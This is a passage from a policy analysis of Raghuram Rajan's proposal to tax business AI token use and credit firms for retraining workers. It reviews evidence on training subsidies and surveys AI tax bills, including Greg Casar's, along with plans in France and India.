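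With that much deadweight, the most generous version of the pilots, at £1,525 per trainee, would have cost between £10,000 and £15,000 for each person who would not otherwise have had the training. If Rajan's credit were worth $3,000 and had the same deadweight, the government would pay $20,000 to $30,000 for each additional worker trained, assuming every firm collected all three instalments.

The pilots also often offered the course for free, covered some of the lost working time with government money, and provided advisers to help employers find a suitable course. If employers still provided little extra training, many of them probably saw no use for the qualification. Firms might respond differently to a subsidy for retraining employees to fill vacancies, since they would benefit directly. But they would also have more reason to do that training without a subsidy.

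The government nonetheless launched a national version of the scheme in April 2006, expecting it to cost £268 million in the first year and £437 million in the second.

Small subsidies may increase training nearly as much as large ones. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, describes a Swiss experiment with training vouchers for adults. Vouchers worth about £90 increased training almost as much as vouchers worth £880 and were about five times as cost-effective, although people may have used the smaller ones for worse courses. These vouchers went to individuals, however, and a firm deciding whether to release an employee for several weeks faces much larger costs than the price of a course.

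### Did Dutch firms train more, or only later?

A Dutch tax deduction is closer to Rajan's credit, because firms claimed it against their own tax bills. From January 1998, firms could deduct an extra 40% of what they spent on training workers aged 40 or over. With a 35% tax on profits, this saved them 14 cents for every guilder of training. A large firm's after-tax cost fell by about a quarter, from 58 cents per guilder to 44.

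Leuven and Oosterbeek (2000), in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training*, used the deduction's age limit to measure its effect. People aged 39 and 41 are otherwise much alike, so a jump in training at 40 probably comes from the tax rule. In a survey from late 1999, 38% of 39-year-olds and 55% of 41-year-olds had taken part in training during the past year. There was no such jump in 1994. A government could easily have presented this 17-percentage-point gap as proof that the deduction worked.

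But the gap could open because firms trained more 41-year-olds or because they trained fewer 39-year-olds. To find out which had happened, the two economists used workers aged 25 to 30 as a guide to how much training there would have been without the deduction, since a firm was unlikely to delay a 27-year-old's course until the age of 40.

| Age | Trained in 1994 | Trained in 1999 | Change, in percentage points | Difference from the change at ages 25 to 30 |
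|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 30 | 38% | 57% | +18.5 | n/a |
| 39 | 42% | 38% | −4.7 | about −23 |
| 41 | 39% | 55% | +15.4 | about −3 |

Training became much more common among younger workers, and 41-year-olds roughly kept up with them, but 39-year-olds fell far behind. Firms had apparently stopped training workers who were about to qualify for the deduction, without giving any more training to those who already qualified. In the published version of their study, Leuven and Oosterbeek attribute the gap mainly to firms postponing training.

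The numbers are less certain than they look in the table. The comparison of 39- and 41-year-olds in 1999 includes only 204 people, and the results depend on the assumption that training at 40 would have grown as quickly as training at 27. The survey was also done less than two years after the law changed, so firms may not yet have provided all the courses they had postponed. If they provided them later, the deduction would look less harmful, though the postponed courses would not count as additional training.

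Firms could also postpone training under Rajan's proposal if they could use the training credit only against the token tax. A low starting rate might leave their tax bills too small to use the full credit, which would give them a reason to wait until the rate rose. Workers whose jobs AI threatened early would then wait the longest for training. A government could avoid this by letting firms carry unused credit forward.

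The Dutch deduction also covered only training relevant to an employee's current job. A firm could claim it for teaching a bookkeeper new accounting software, but not for retraining the bookkeeper as a sales representative. This rule made claims easier to check but excluded training for a different job, which matters most when AI takes over the current one.

### Grants from American states

Studies of US state grants are more favourable to subsidies. Holzer, Block and colleagues (1993), in *Are Training Subsidies for Firms Effective?*, used three years of data on manufacturers that had applied for Michigan state training grants. Firms that received a grant gave their workers far more hours of training, but this was a one-time increase. They also scrapped a smaller share of their products, and that improvement lasted longer.

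The Michigan study compares applicants with one another, which is a strength because every firm in it wanted to train. This may also explain why its result differs from England's. Michigan's firms had to apply for money to train their own workers, while the English evaluation covered all eligible employers, most of whom showed no interest. A subsidy can lead the few firms that apply to train more and still have little effect on training across the country. But the increase in Michigan was a one-off, which is a poor sign for Rajan's hope that firms will retrain people periodically.

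Dillon and colleagues followed firms for longer. They matched each firm that received a state grant with one that did not, in the same industry and with similar trends in employment and online job advertising over the previous five years. Five years after the grant, employment was about 15% higher at the subsidised firms than at their matches. The subsidised firms also advertised more lower-skilled jobs and asked for college degrees less often.

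These grants share several features with Rajan's credit. Most states require firms to keep trainees for a set period, and they usually also require a pay rise and a recognised qualification. Firms typically must pay half the training costs. The median grant is $1,000 per trainee and the average is $2,240, compared with $3,000 for the illustrative credit.

Dillon and colleagues conclude that the grants did not just replace money firms would have spent anyway, because something at the firms changed afterwards. That conclusion depends on how well the matching worked, and it could account for firms' past but not their plans. A firm that expects large orders next year has good reason to apply for a training grant now. The effect is also suspiciously large. The average recipient had 225 employees, so a 15% increase is about 34 jobs. Even if the state had paid the average grant for 100 trainees,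 it would have spent only $224,000, or less than $7,000 per job. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the grants.

A smaller group of firms in the study, which mainly trained people in production skills, most resembles Rajan's AI adopters. These firms appeared to be preparing their staff to work alongside automated machinery. Their employment grew after the grant, but they did not advertise more vacancies than similar firms, which suggests that the training helped them keep people or avoid layoffs. This is the most direct support for Rajan's idea in any of these studies. But the data cover firms, not individual workers, so they can't show whether the people who stayed were the ones who were trained.

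Most firms that described their training plans instead wanted professional skills, such as leadership and process management. The grants also went disproportionately to large, old and well-paying firms, although several states said they preferred small ones. Rajan's credit would probably follow the same pattern, because large firms have staff to handle the paperwork and can spread the cost of a course over more people.

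### Combining a charge on firms with money for training

Under one option Rajan proposes, firms could use the credit only against the token tax, so they would choose between training people and paying the government. Britain's apprenticeship levy works in much the same way. Since April 2017, employers with a pay bill above £3 million a year have paid 0.5% of the amount above that. In England the money goes into an account that employers can spend on approved apprenticeships, and under the original rules they lost whatever they had not used within two years.

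The levy did not produce more apprenticeships. According to official figures, apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 495,000 in the 2016–17 academic year to 376,000 in 2017–18, and were about 340,000 in 2023–24. The levy was not the only cause, because the government also tightened the rules on what counted as an apprenticeship and asked smaller employers to pay part of the cost. No comparable part of England was exempt from these changes, so the levy's own effect is hard to isolate.

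The mix of apprenticeships changed even more than the number. The lowest level fell from about half of all starts before the levy to about a fifth in 2023–24, while university-level apprenticeships rose from about 7% to more than a third. Some employers used their levy accounts for management courses for established staff, which many of them would previously have paid for themselves. This is predictable when the money expires, because the easiest way to use it is to find existing training that qualifies. A firm with a large token-tax bill would be tempted to do the same.

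The levy is also a tax on wages, so a large employer pays more when it hires someone. Rajan's token tax would have the advantage of funding training without making employees more expensive.

California created a similar scheme, the Employment Training Panel, in 1982. It reimburses firms for approved training with money from a tax on employers, collected alongside their unemployment-insurance contributions. King describes it as the oldest and largest state training fund financed this way. In the recession that followed the dot-com boom, unemployment benefits depleted the states' insurance funds and the money for training ran out. That is bad timing if, as Goldman Sachs has found, firms save their automation layoffs for downturns. Revenue from a token tax might hold up better, since firms that replace workers with AI in a recession would buy more tokens.

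A government could also bypass employers and subsidise workers who pay for their own courses. The Netherlands did this with an income-tax deduction, which *Using Tax Deductions to Promote Lifelong Learning* (2017) evaluated with tax returns from the whole population. Single people on low incomes did not respond to it. Among those on high incomes, the larger tax saving in a higher bracket raised the probability of using the deduction by 10%. Tax relief for individuals therefore seems unlikely to reach call-centre workers, and leaving the decision to employers at least spares workers from paying for a course and waiting for a refund.

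### Does public training help people find work?

A subsidy could pay for many new courses without protecting the workers who take them. Rajan wants firms to train employees who still have jobs, but the evidence is mostly about other groups. The largest US studies follow people who were out of work or on low incomes.

People who choose to train may be more determined than people who don't, so comparing the two can make training look better than it is. King therefore relies on experiments that offer help to people chosen at random. The best known is the National JTPA Study, which ran from 1985 to 1993 and tested what was then the main federal training programme on about 20,000 applicants. Over 30 months, the programme raised the earnings of women who enrolled by about 15% and of men by about 8%, but it did not help young people.

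A later experiment in 28 areas across the country tested the programme that replaced it, the Workforce Investment Act. Personal help from job centre staff raised people's earnings. Offering them funded training as well produced no further gain within 30 months. But many people refused this funding paid for a course another way, so the experiment measured the value of the funding more than that of training.

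*Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*, by Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, examined training under the same act in two states, without random assignment. It found moderate gains in employment and earnings for adults in general but none for "dislocated workers", the programme's term for people who have been laid off. Experienced workers who lose their jobs often lose pay that depended on knowing one firm or industry well, and a short course can't make up for that loss.

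Programmes that train people for a particular industry do much better. They choose a sector with local vacancies, such as health care or information technology, select applicants who are likely to finish, and teach skills that many employers recognise. Lawrence Katz and three co-authors reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found lasting earnings gains of roughly an eighth to a third, according to Dillon and colleagues. Participants earned more mainly because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations, not just because they found work.

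These results support Rajan's views that training works better when it leads to jobs employers are trying to fill, and that general skills can be worth teaching. But the programmes select their trainees carefully and provide support such as career advice, so the gains would probably be smaller if training were extended to everyone whose job AI eliminates. The programmes also tend to move people into a different industry, which a firm spending its own money has little reason to do.

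### Retraining after a factory closes

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, is the closest American precedent for helping workers after an economic shock. It paid for long courses and extended people's unemployment benefits during the training. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants still earned less in the fourth year than similar laid-off workers who had not taken part.

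Benjamin Hyman, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reached a more favourable conclusion. Federal investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some investigators were stricter than others. Hyman compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones. Workers who qualified gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Their annual advantage shrank and had disappeared by the end of the decade.

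The two findings differ partly because the studies measured results after different lengths of time. A worker who spends two years in college at first earns less than one who takes the first available job, and needs time to catch up. Hyman's comparison is also fairer because workers could not choose their investigator. If he is right, retraining displaced workers can pay off, but the cost comes first and the benefits do not last a whole career.

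Training people before they lose their jobs, as Rajan proposes, would avoid most of the initial loss of earnings, because employees keep their wages while they learn. It might also prevent the gap in employment that can make a laid-off worker less attractive to other firms. These are good reasons to expect better results from his approach, but the studies of displaced workers can't confirm that it would produce them.

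The evidence on people who are still employed is weaker because few experiments exist. Levine concluded that employer-supported training raises wages or makes jobs more stable. But employers tend to train people they already want to keep, who would have had more secure jobs anyway. The Dutch deduction helps avoid this problem because turning forty changed an employee's chance of being trained but should not by itself have changed their wage. Leuven and Oosterbeek found no significant effect of training on pay, although their estimate was very imprecise and covered only the first year. They did not measure whether trained workers were more likely to keep their jobs, the outcome that matters more to Rajan.

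### Can workers in AI-exposed jobs retrain?

Hyman, with Lahey and other colleagues, has since studied retraining for workers whose jobs AI could change (*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, 2025). They used records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the current federal programme, and its predecessor. They sorted workers' previous occupations by how suitable the tasks were for machine learning, then compared each trainee with a similar worker who had received only help finding a job.

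In the first version of the study, which covered 2012 to 2023, trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. That is close to $5,900 a year for people who had been earning about $40,000. Their gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Exposed workers who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained only about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than those who trained for other work.

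In the latest version, which adds data for 2024, the gain for workers from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI.

The economists could follow earnings for only three quarters after training, and only 22% of the training records they started with included complete occupation codes. Trainees may also have been more motivated than the people they were matched with. The high returns came when employers were short of staff, and the first version of the study suggests that a certificate helped more when firms had to consider people they would normally have rejected. If so, retraining would raise earnings less in a recession, when more people needed it. But David Card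 and two co-authors reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found some evidence that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce.

A second study of the same programme found less encouraging results. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analysed more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023. The programme rarely moved people into work with fewer routine tasks, and many participants returned to their old field. When participants did well, it was mostly because their wages rose, which may only have been a recovery from unusually low pay.

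The findings of the two studies can both be true, because a small number of people may change occupation and gain a lot from it. Hyman and colleagues explain why some trainees gained more than similar people who did not train, while the second study measures how often participants changed the kind of work they did. The studies also classify jobs differently, one by how routine the work is and the other by its exposure to language models, and a job can involve little routine work and still be highly exposed. Both studies would support spending more of the training budget on moving people into different work, though it is unclear how many more people could make the change.

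Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate that 6.1 million US workers are in occupations where exposure to AI is high and workers have little capacity to adapt if they lose their jobs. Most are in clerical and administrative roles. A $3,000 credit for each of the 6.1 million workers would cost up to $18.3 billion, more than five years of revenue from a 3% tax on OpenAI and Anthropic. This assumes that only these workers would be eligible, but Rajan's rules would not limit the credit to them.

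Research on training by employers who adopt AI is at an early stage. A New York Fed survey reported in the Harvard Gazette (2025) found that many of these firms are retraining staff rather than laying them off. In a Danish survey of workers in occupations highly exposed to ChatGPT, 43% said the need for more training was the biggest barrier to using it. But firms usually decide to train staff when they decide to adopt AI, so it is hard to tell which decision affected jobs. There does not yet appear to be a randomised trial testing whether employees who receive AI training are more likely to have a job several years later.

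### Do employers know best what to teach?

Industry-based programmes teach what local employers are asking for, and their success supports Rajan's view that firms know best what their employees could retrain for. A Brazilian study that Dillon and colleagues mention also supports this view. In that study, a public programme that took advice from employers raised re-employment by twice as much as a more traditional one. In older, non-experimental research that King reviews, subsidised on-the-job training was among the most effective kinds of help for the unemployed.

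In all these cases, though, employers were describing vacancies they already had. It is much easier to know what a claims department needs today than what it will need in three years. A firm might retrain its claims handlers to check letters written by AI, only for the next model to make the checking unnecessary. Neither the firm nor the government could have been sure of that in advance, but the firm's mistake would mostly hurt the employees, who would have spent their time learning the wrong skill.

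A firm's interests also differ from its workers'. The best new career for a claims handler may be in nursing, but her employer has no nursing jobs. If a firm chooses the course, it will usually choose one that leads to a job in the same firm, and often to more work with the same AI tools. Hyman and colleagues studied displaced and low-income workers and found that those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained less than those who trained for other occupations. This result may not hold for employees who stay with their firm and already know its business, but it is a reason not to rely on employers alone.

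The periodic retraining that Rajan recommends partly addresses the problem of skills going out of date. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how long each new skill lasts. The $6,000 course that makes a claims handler worth $4,000 a year more pays for itself only if AI leaves the skill useful for at least 18 months. Each course produces a net gain of $2,000 if the skill lasts two years, but a net loss of $2,000 if it lasts only one.

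No study has tested repeated retraining directly. Dillon and colleagues measured what happened after a firm's first grant. About 20% of the firms they examined received more than one, but the economists did not compare those firms with firms that trained once. In Michigan, the increase in training hours did not last beyond one round. States that keep records of repeat grants could link them to workers' earnings and see whether people who retrained several times stayed employed longer than those who retrained once.

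## Has any government adopted either measure?

No government appears to have enacted a tax aimed at business use of AI, but several countries and US states have subsidised training for years or tax employers that do too little of it. Rajan's remark that few governments have such policies therefore overstates how common the tax is and understates how common training measures are. A bill to tax AI use has been introduced in the US Congress. India, where his proposal drew wide coverage, is instead offering a long tax holiday to foreign companies that use its data centres.

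### Taxes that already reach some AI

In May, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) surveyed countries' many proposals to tax AI and named no AI tax in force. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a token tax beside many older taxes that governments could extend to AI, such as sales taxes.

Some of those older taxes probably already apply to AI tokens. Many US states tax software or data processing, even when the buyer is a business. According to TaxProf Blog, a state's treatment of tokens should depend on what they entitle the buyer to receive, which is usually a service and not a copy of the model. Chicago's tax on using software on someone else's computers, which was 11% in 2025, probably covers paid access to an AI model. That rate is higher than the 10% Gabriel Weinberg suggested for tokens, but the tax also applies to other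 software, such as payroll software, so it does little to favour employees over AI in particular.

On 30 October 2026 the French National Assembly approved a charge on companies of €0.055 for each gigabyte of digital content they send to users in France. The measure is part of the 2027 budget debate, and parliament could still remove it. It resembles the tax Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, used to mock token taxes when he asked people to imagine a "bit tax" in 1995, as The AI Daily Brief recorded. Qazinform's *France has a new tax for every gigabyte* reports that the charge would be capped at 15% of a company's French revenue or 2% of its total revenue. A similar cap would limit the damage from a fixed tax on very cheap tokens.

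### Training credits and levies in force

Governments have much more experience with the other half of Rajan's plan, rewarding retraining. Quebec requires employers with a payroll above C$2 million to spend 1% of it on training or pay the shortfall into a public fund. French employers pay up to 1% of wages towards training. Singapore charges a small training levy and lets firms deduct four times what they spend on approved courses, up to a limit. At Singapore's 17% corporate tax rate, a profitable firm saves S$680 in tax on a S$1,000 course. The US state of Georgia has long offered a tax credit for half the direct cost of retraining employees to use new technology, up to $500 per programme.

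Britain has an apprenticeship levy, although apprenticeships fell after it began, and California has a training fund. The retention condition also has precedents in many American state training grants and in South Korea's employment credit. Rajan combines the two in a tax credit for training that a firm collects only while the worker stays employed somewhere. That combination seems to be new, as does letting firms set the credit against a tax on AI. A bill before the US Congress, which FedScoop described, would create an AI training credit with neither feature.

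### Greg Casar's tax on AI providers

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has proposed the most developed token tax. He first made the case in May 2026 in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, an article for The American Prospect. Like Rajan, he objects that a firm saves payroll tax when it replaces a worker with AI. He wanted AI providers to pay the tax, at a higher rate for use by big corporations than by individuals. He also wanted to measure the computing power companies used, to stop them from gaming their token counts.

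Casar wants the tax to save jobs as well as raise money. He expects critics to say it would slow the adoption of AI, and calls this "a feature as much as a bug" because workers would have more time to adapt. His view is closer to Rajan's position in November than in August, when Rajan wanted a rate low enough not to impede AI.

On 6 August Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees. A fourth Democrat has since joined the bill's sponsors. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, the bill lapses and Casar will have to introduce it again.

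Providers of large AI models would pay either 2% of the market value of the tokens they process or 3% of what they charge for AI services, whichever is higher, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill tracker PRIA. The 3% charge would also cover some dealings with related companies. A provider that sold $100 million of tokens at market prices would pay $3 million, because the 2% charge would come to only $2 million. If it also gave away $100 million of tokens through a free chatbot, the 2% charge would rise to $4 million, and it would pay that instead. For ordinary sales to businesses, the tax would therefore amount to 3% of revenue.

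The higher rate for corporate use seems to have disappeared since May. Neither PRIA nor Casar's own office mentions it in describing the bill.

The bill does try to tax firms that run open-weight models themselves. Such a firm would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Officials would have to determine why the firm had installed the model. An insurer that stopped replacing retiring claims handlers could say it had installed the model only to answer customers faster.

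The rates would rise with unemployment, starting at 2% and 3% while U-4 is at or below 5%. U-4 counts unemployed people plus those who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. If firms save their automation layoffs for recessions, a tax that rises in a recession is better timed than Rajan's, which would start low and go up with experience. But unemployment figures rise after the layoffs, and they also rise in recessions unrelated to AI.

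The money would pay for jobs through a new Work Protection Administration, modelled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and others to hire people for work such as child care and building housing. Up to 20% of the fund could go to existing federal training programmes. Casar supports retraining, but compares relying on it alone during mass unemployment to offering swimming lessons to passengers on the Titanic. Rajan's credit has the same limit, since a firm can't collect it for long on people nobody will employ.

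At 3%, the tax would raise about $3.5 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a fifth of that went to training and each job cost $70,000 with benefits, the rest would pay for about 40,000 jobs. A rise of one percentage point in US unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and employing them all would cost $119 billion a year, roughly the two companies' entire revenue. Other providers would pay too, and AI companies would presumably earn far more by the time they had put that many people out of work, but the rate would probably still have to rise well above 3%. The tax would be a weak deterrent at the start, adding $180 to a $6,000 token bill.

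Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little money if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. That would be true of a tax on layoffs, but a tax on AI sales would still raise a lot if firms bought AI mainly to help their staff.

### Other American plans

Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes several of the bills and drafts in the table. The table also includes a token tax that Tom Steyer pledged while running for governor of California, a plan by Senator Brian Schatz that Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?* reported second-hand, and an opinion article by Senator Elizabeth Warren that Common Dreams covered.

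| Plan | Stage | What it would tax | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyer | Campaign pledge | Large companies' AI use, per token | A sovereign wealth fund |
| Kelly | Senate bill, September | Companies that benefit most from AI | A trust fund for workers and communities |
| Sanders | Senate bill, June | Half the shares of the largest AI companies, once | A public fund that could pay people directly |
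| Wyden | Draft, August | Data-centre operators' gross receipts | Undecided, with priority for people AI harms |
| Salinas | House bill, August | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure |
| Schatz | Reported plan | AI | Retraining, income support and public hiring |
| Warren | Opinion article, May | AI | Programmes such as universal health care |

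Steyer's pledge is closest to Rajan's idea, because his campaign said it would cover large-scale corporate use, not consumers. But he didn't say what fraction of a cent he would charge. Kelly's bill, announced in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026), has a similar purpose to Casar's. Sanders's tax, described in a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would do almost nothing to discourage layoffs, because taking half of a company's shares once would not raise the price employers pay for its tokens.

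Wyden and Senator Mark Warner also propose to stop data-centre owners from deducting the full cost of their equipment immediately. This would remove that tax break directly, without charging token buyers such as banks and hospitals.

These plans come almost entirely from Democrats and their allies, but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" in CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Voters also seem open to such taxes. Ramzanali cites one poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, and another in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. Political groups published both polls, and the tax in the second would be much harder to collect than one on tokens.

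### Who in the technology industry supports a tax?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Weinberg of DuckDuckGo have both proposed taxes that their own companies would have to pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Bill Gates also wants to tax tokens and robots, because the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." In April OpenAI suggested that governments raise taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or explore taxes related to automated labour.

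An AI company risks little by supporting a general idea. When Fortune asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they backed the taxes currently proposed, neither answered. Both have shown more interest in public investment funds, according to Thomson Reuters. Amodei has argued that wealthy people have a practical reason to support progressive taxation, because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob."

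### Productivity, competitiveness and profits

Libertarian and free-market groups object most strongly. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* compares a compute tax to cigarette taxes, which governments use to reduce smoking. AI also speeds up medical research and engineering, so making all of it more expensive would reduce useful work along with the automation people fear. ITIF opposes robot taxes for similar reasons, because it sees productivity growth as the main source of higher living standards.

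This criticism is fair, since the tax treats a nurse's diagnostic assistant the same as a call-centre bot, but how much it matters depends on the rate. If token use falls by about 1% for each 1% rise in price, a 3% tax would reduce it by about 3%, which is hard to reconcile with Reason Foundation's claim that the costs would far exceed any benefits. Because a low rate would reduce token use only slightly, it would do little harm to productivity but also save few jobs. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect an AI tax to slow adoption but warn that it may not raise enough to deal with the national debt.

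Several critics would rather tax the profits that AI produces. Casar replies that employers may lay people off long before AI companies make a profit, and Ramzanali notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. But the employers that save on wages are profitable, and a corporate tax applies to their profits. A profits tax is a reasonable way to share the gains from AI, but it gives employers no reason to choose a worker over AI.

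Opponents are also trying to rule out AI taxes in advance. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) promotes a model law that would ban special taxes on computing power, AI subscriptions and income from AI. Even without such a law, a state token tax might face a legal challenge, because a federal law already bars states from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce.

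### Would broader fiscal tools work better?

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider the problem from the perspective of the federal budget in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*. They set out four scenarios over 30 years. In the mildest, AI raises everyone's income proportionally and nobody loses work. In the harshest, the number of workers falls by 6% and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Because they don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, they favor policies that would be useful in several of them.

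A token tax does poorly by that standard because, in the mildest future, it would tax a technology that was making everyone better off. The three economists mention taxes on AI without endorsing or rejecting them, and say much more about general measures. For example, eliminating payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%, regardless of what had put their jobs at risk. They warn that it would also weaken the idea that workers earn their Social Security benefits. Higher taxes on capital could raise large sums in the harshest future, but would reduce investment somewhat.

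They also consider public jobs in construction and care, both of which Casar's plan would fund. They argue that construction can't quickly absorb large numbers of people, because it needs more skilled labour and equipment than it did in the 1930s, and that care for children and older people is more promising.

According to Dynan and colleagues, Rajan's training credit for existing staff would miss young people who need junior jobs. These jobs are partly apprenticeships, and firms may offer too few because the people they train often leave. The shortage could become much worse if AI takes over the routine work that used to cover the cost of employing a beginner. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments might subsidise employers to coordinate on junior positions.

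### India

Few economists, business groups or officials appear to have answered Rajan directly, even in India, where NDTV Profit (*Tax AI Token Use, Reward Training*) and other outlets covered his plan. The clearest response comes from J. B. Mohapatra, a former chairman of the Central Board of Direct Taxes, which runs India's income tax. In a September interview with Sangeetha G, he said the 21-year tax holiday for companies using Indian data centres creates a "dichotomy" in taxing AI. He also said the calls to tax AI come from the Democratic side of American politics.

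India's tax holiday and a token tax conflict more in their aims than in law. Until 2047, the holiday exempts foreign cloud companies from Indian tax on income they earn through Indian data centres. A token tax would fall on what Indian firms pay for AI. The holiday's terms could even make the token tax easier to collect, because they require foreign companies to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, and the authorities could make that reseller add the tax.

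Tax treaties are another constraint, because they generally stop India from taxing a foreign company's business profits unless the company has a fixed base there. A charge on purchases can fall outside these treaties, and India has imposed such charges before. Besides its tax on online advertising, it charged foreign companies 2% on online sales from 2020 to 2024, a charge that may have covered some early AI subscriptions. The US government called the 2% charge discriminatory and threatened tariffs, and India has since abolished both taxes.

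American politics could also disrupt the data-centre policy. On 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centres abroad. International Business Times UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) reports that he gave no rate and named no law that would allow the tax.

The Indian government does not appear to have responded to Rajan's proposal. It already pays employers to hire and keep workers, though not to retrain them, under a scheme that began in August 2025. A firm can receive up to 3,000 rupees a month (a little over $30) for each additional employee who stays at least six months. The payments last two years, or four in manufacturing.

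India's IT-services industry employs nearly six million people and sells most of its work abroad. According to Business Today, Rajan recognises the risk to these jobs but expects the change to be gradual. Refunding the tax on AI tokens for exported work would keep these companies competitive, but it would also spare the firms whose staff are most exposed to AI most of the tax.
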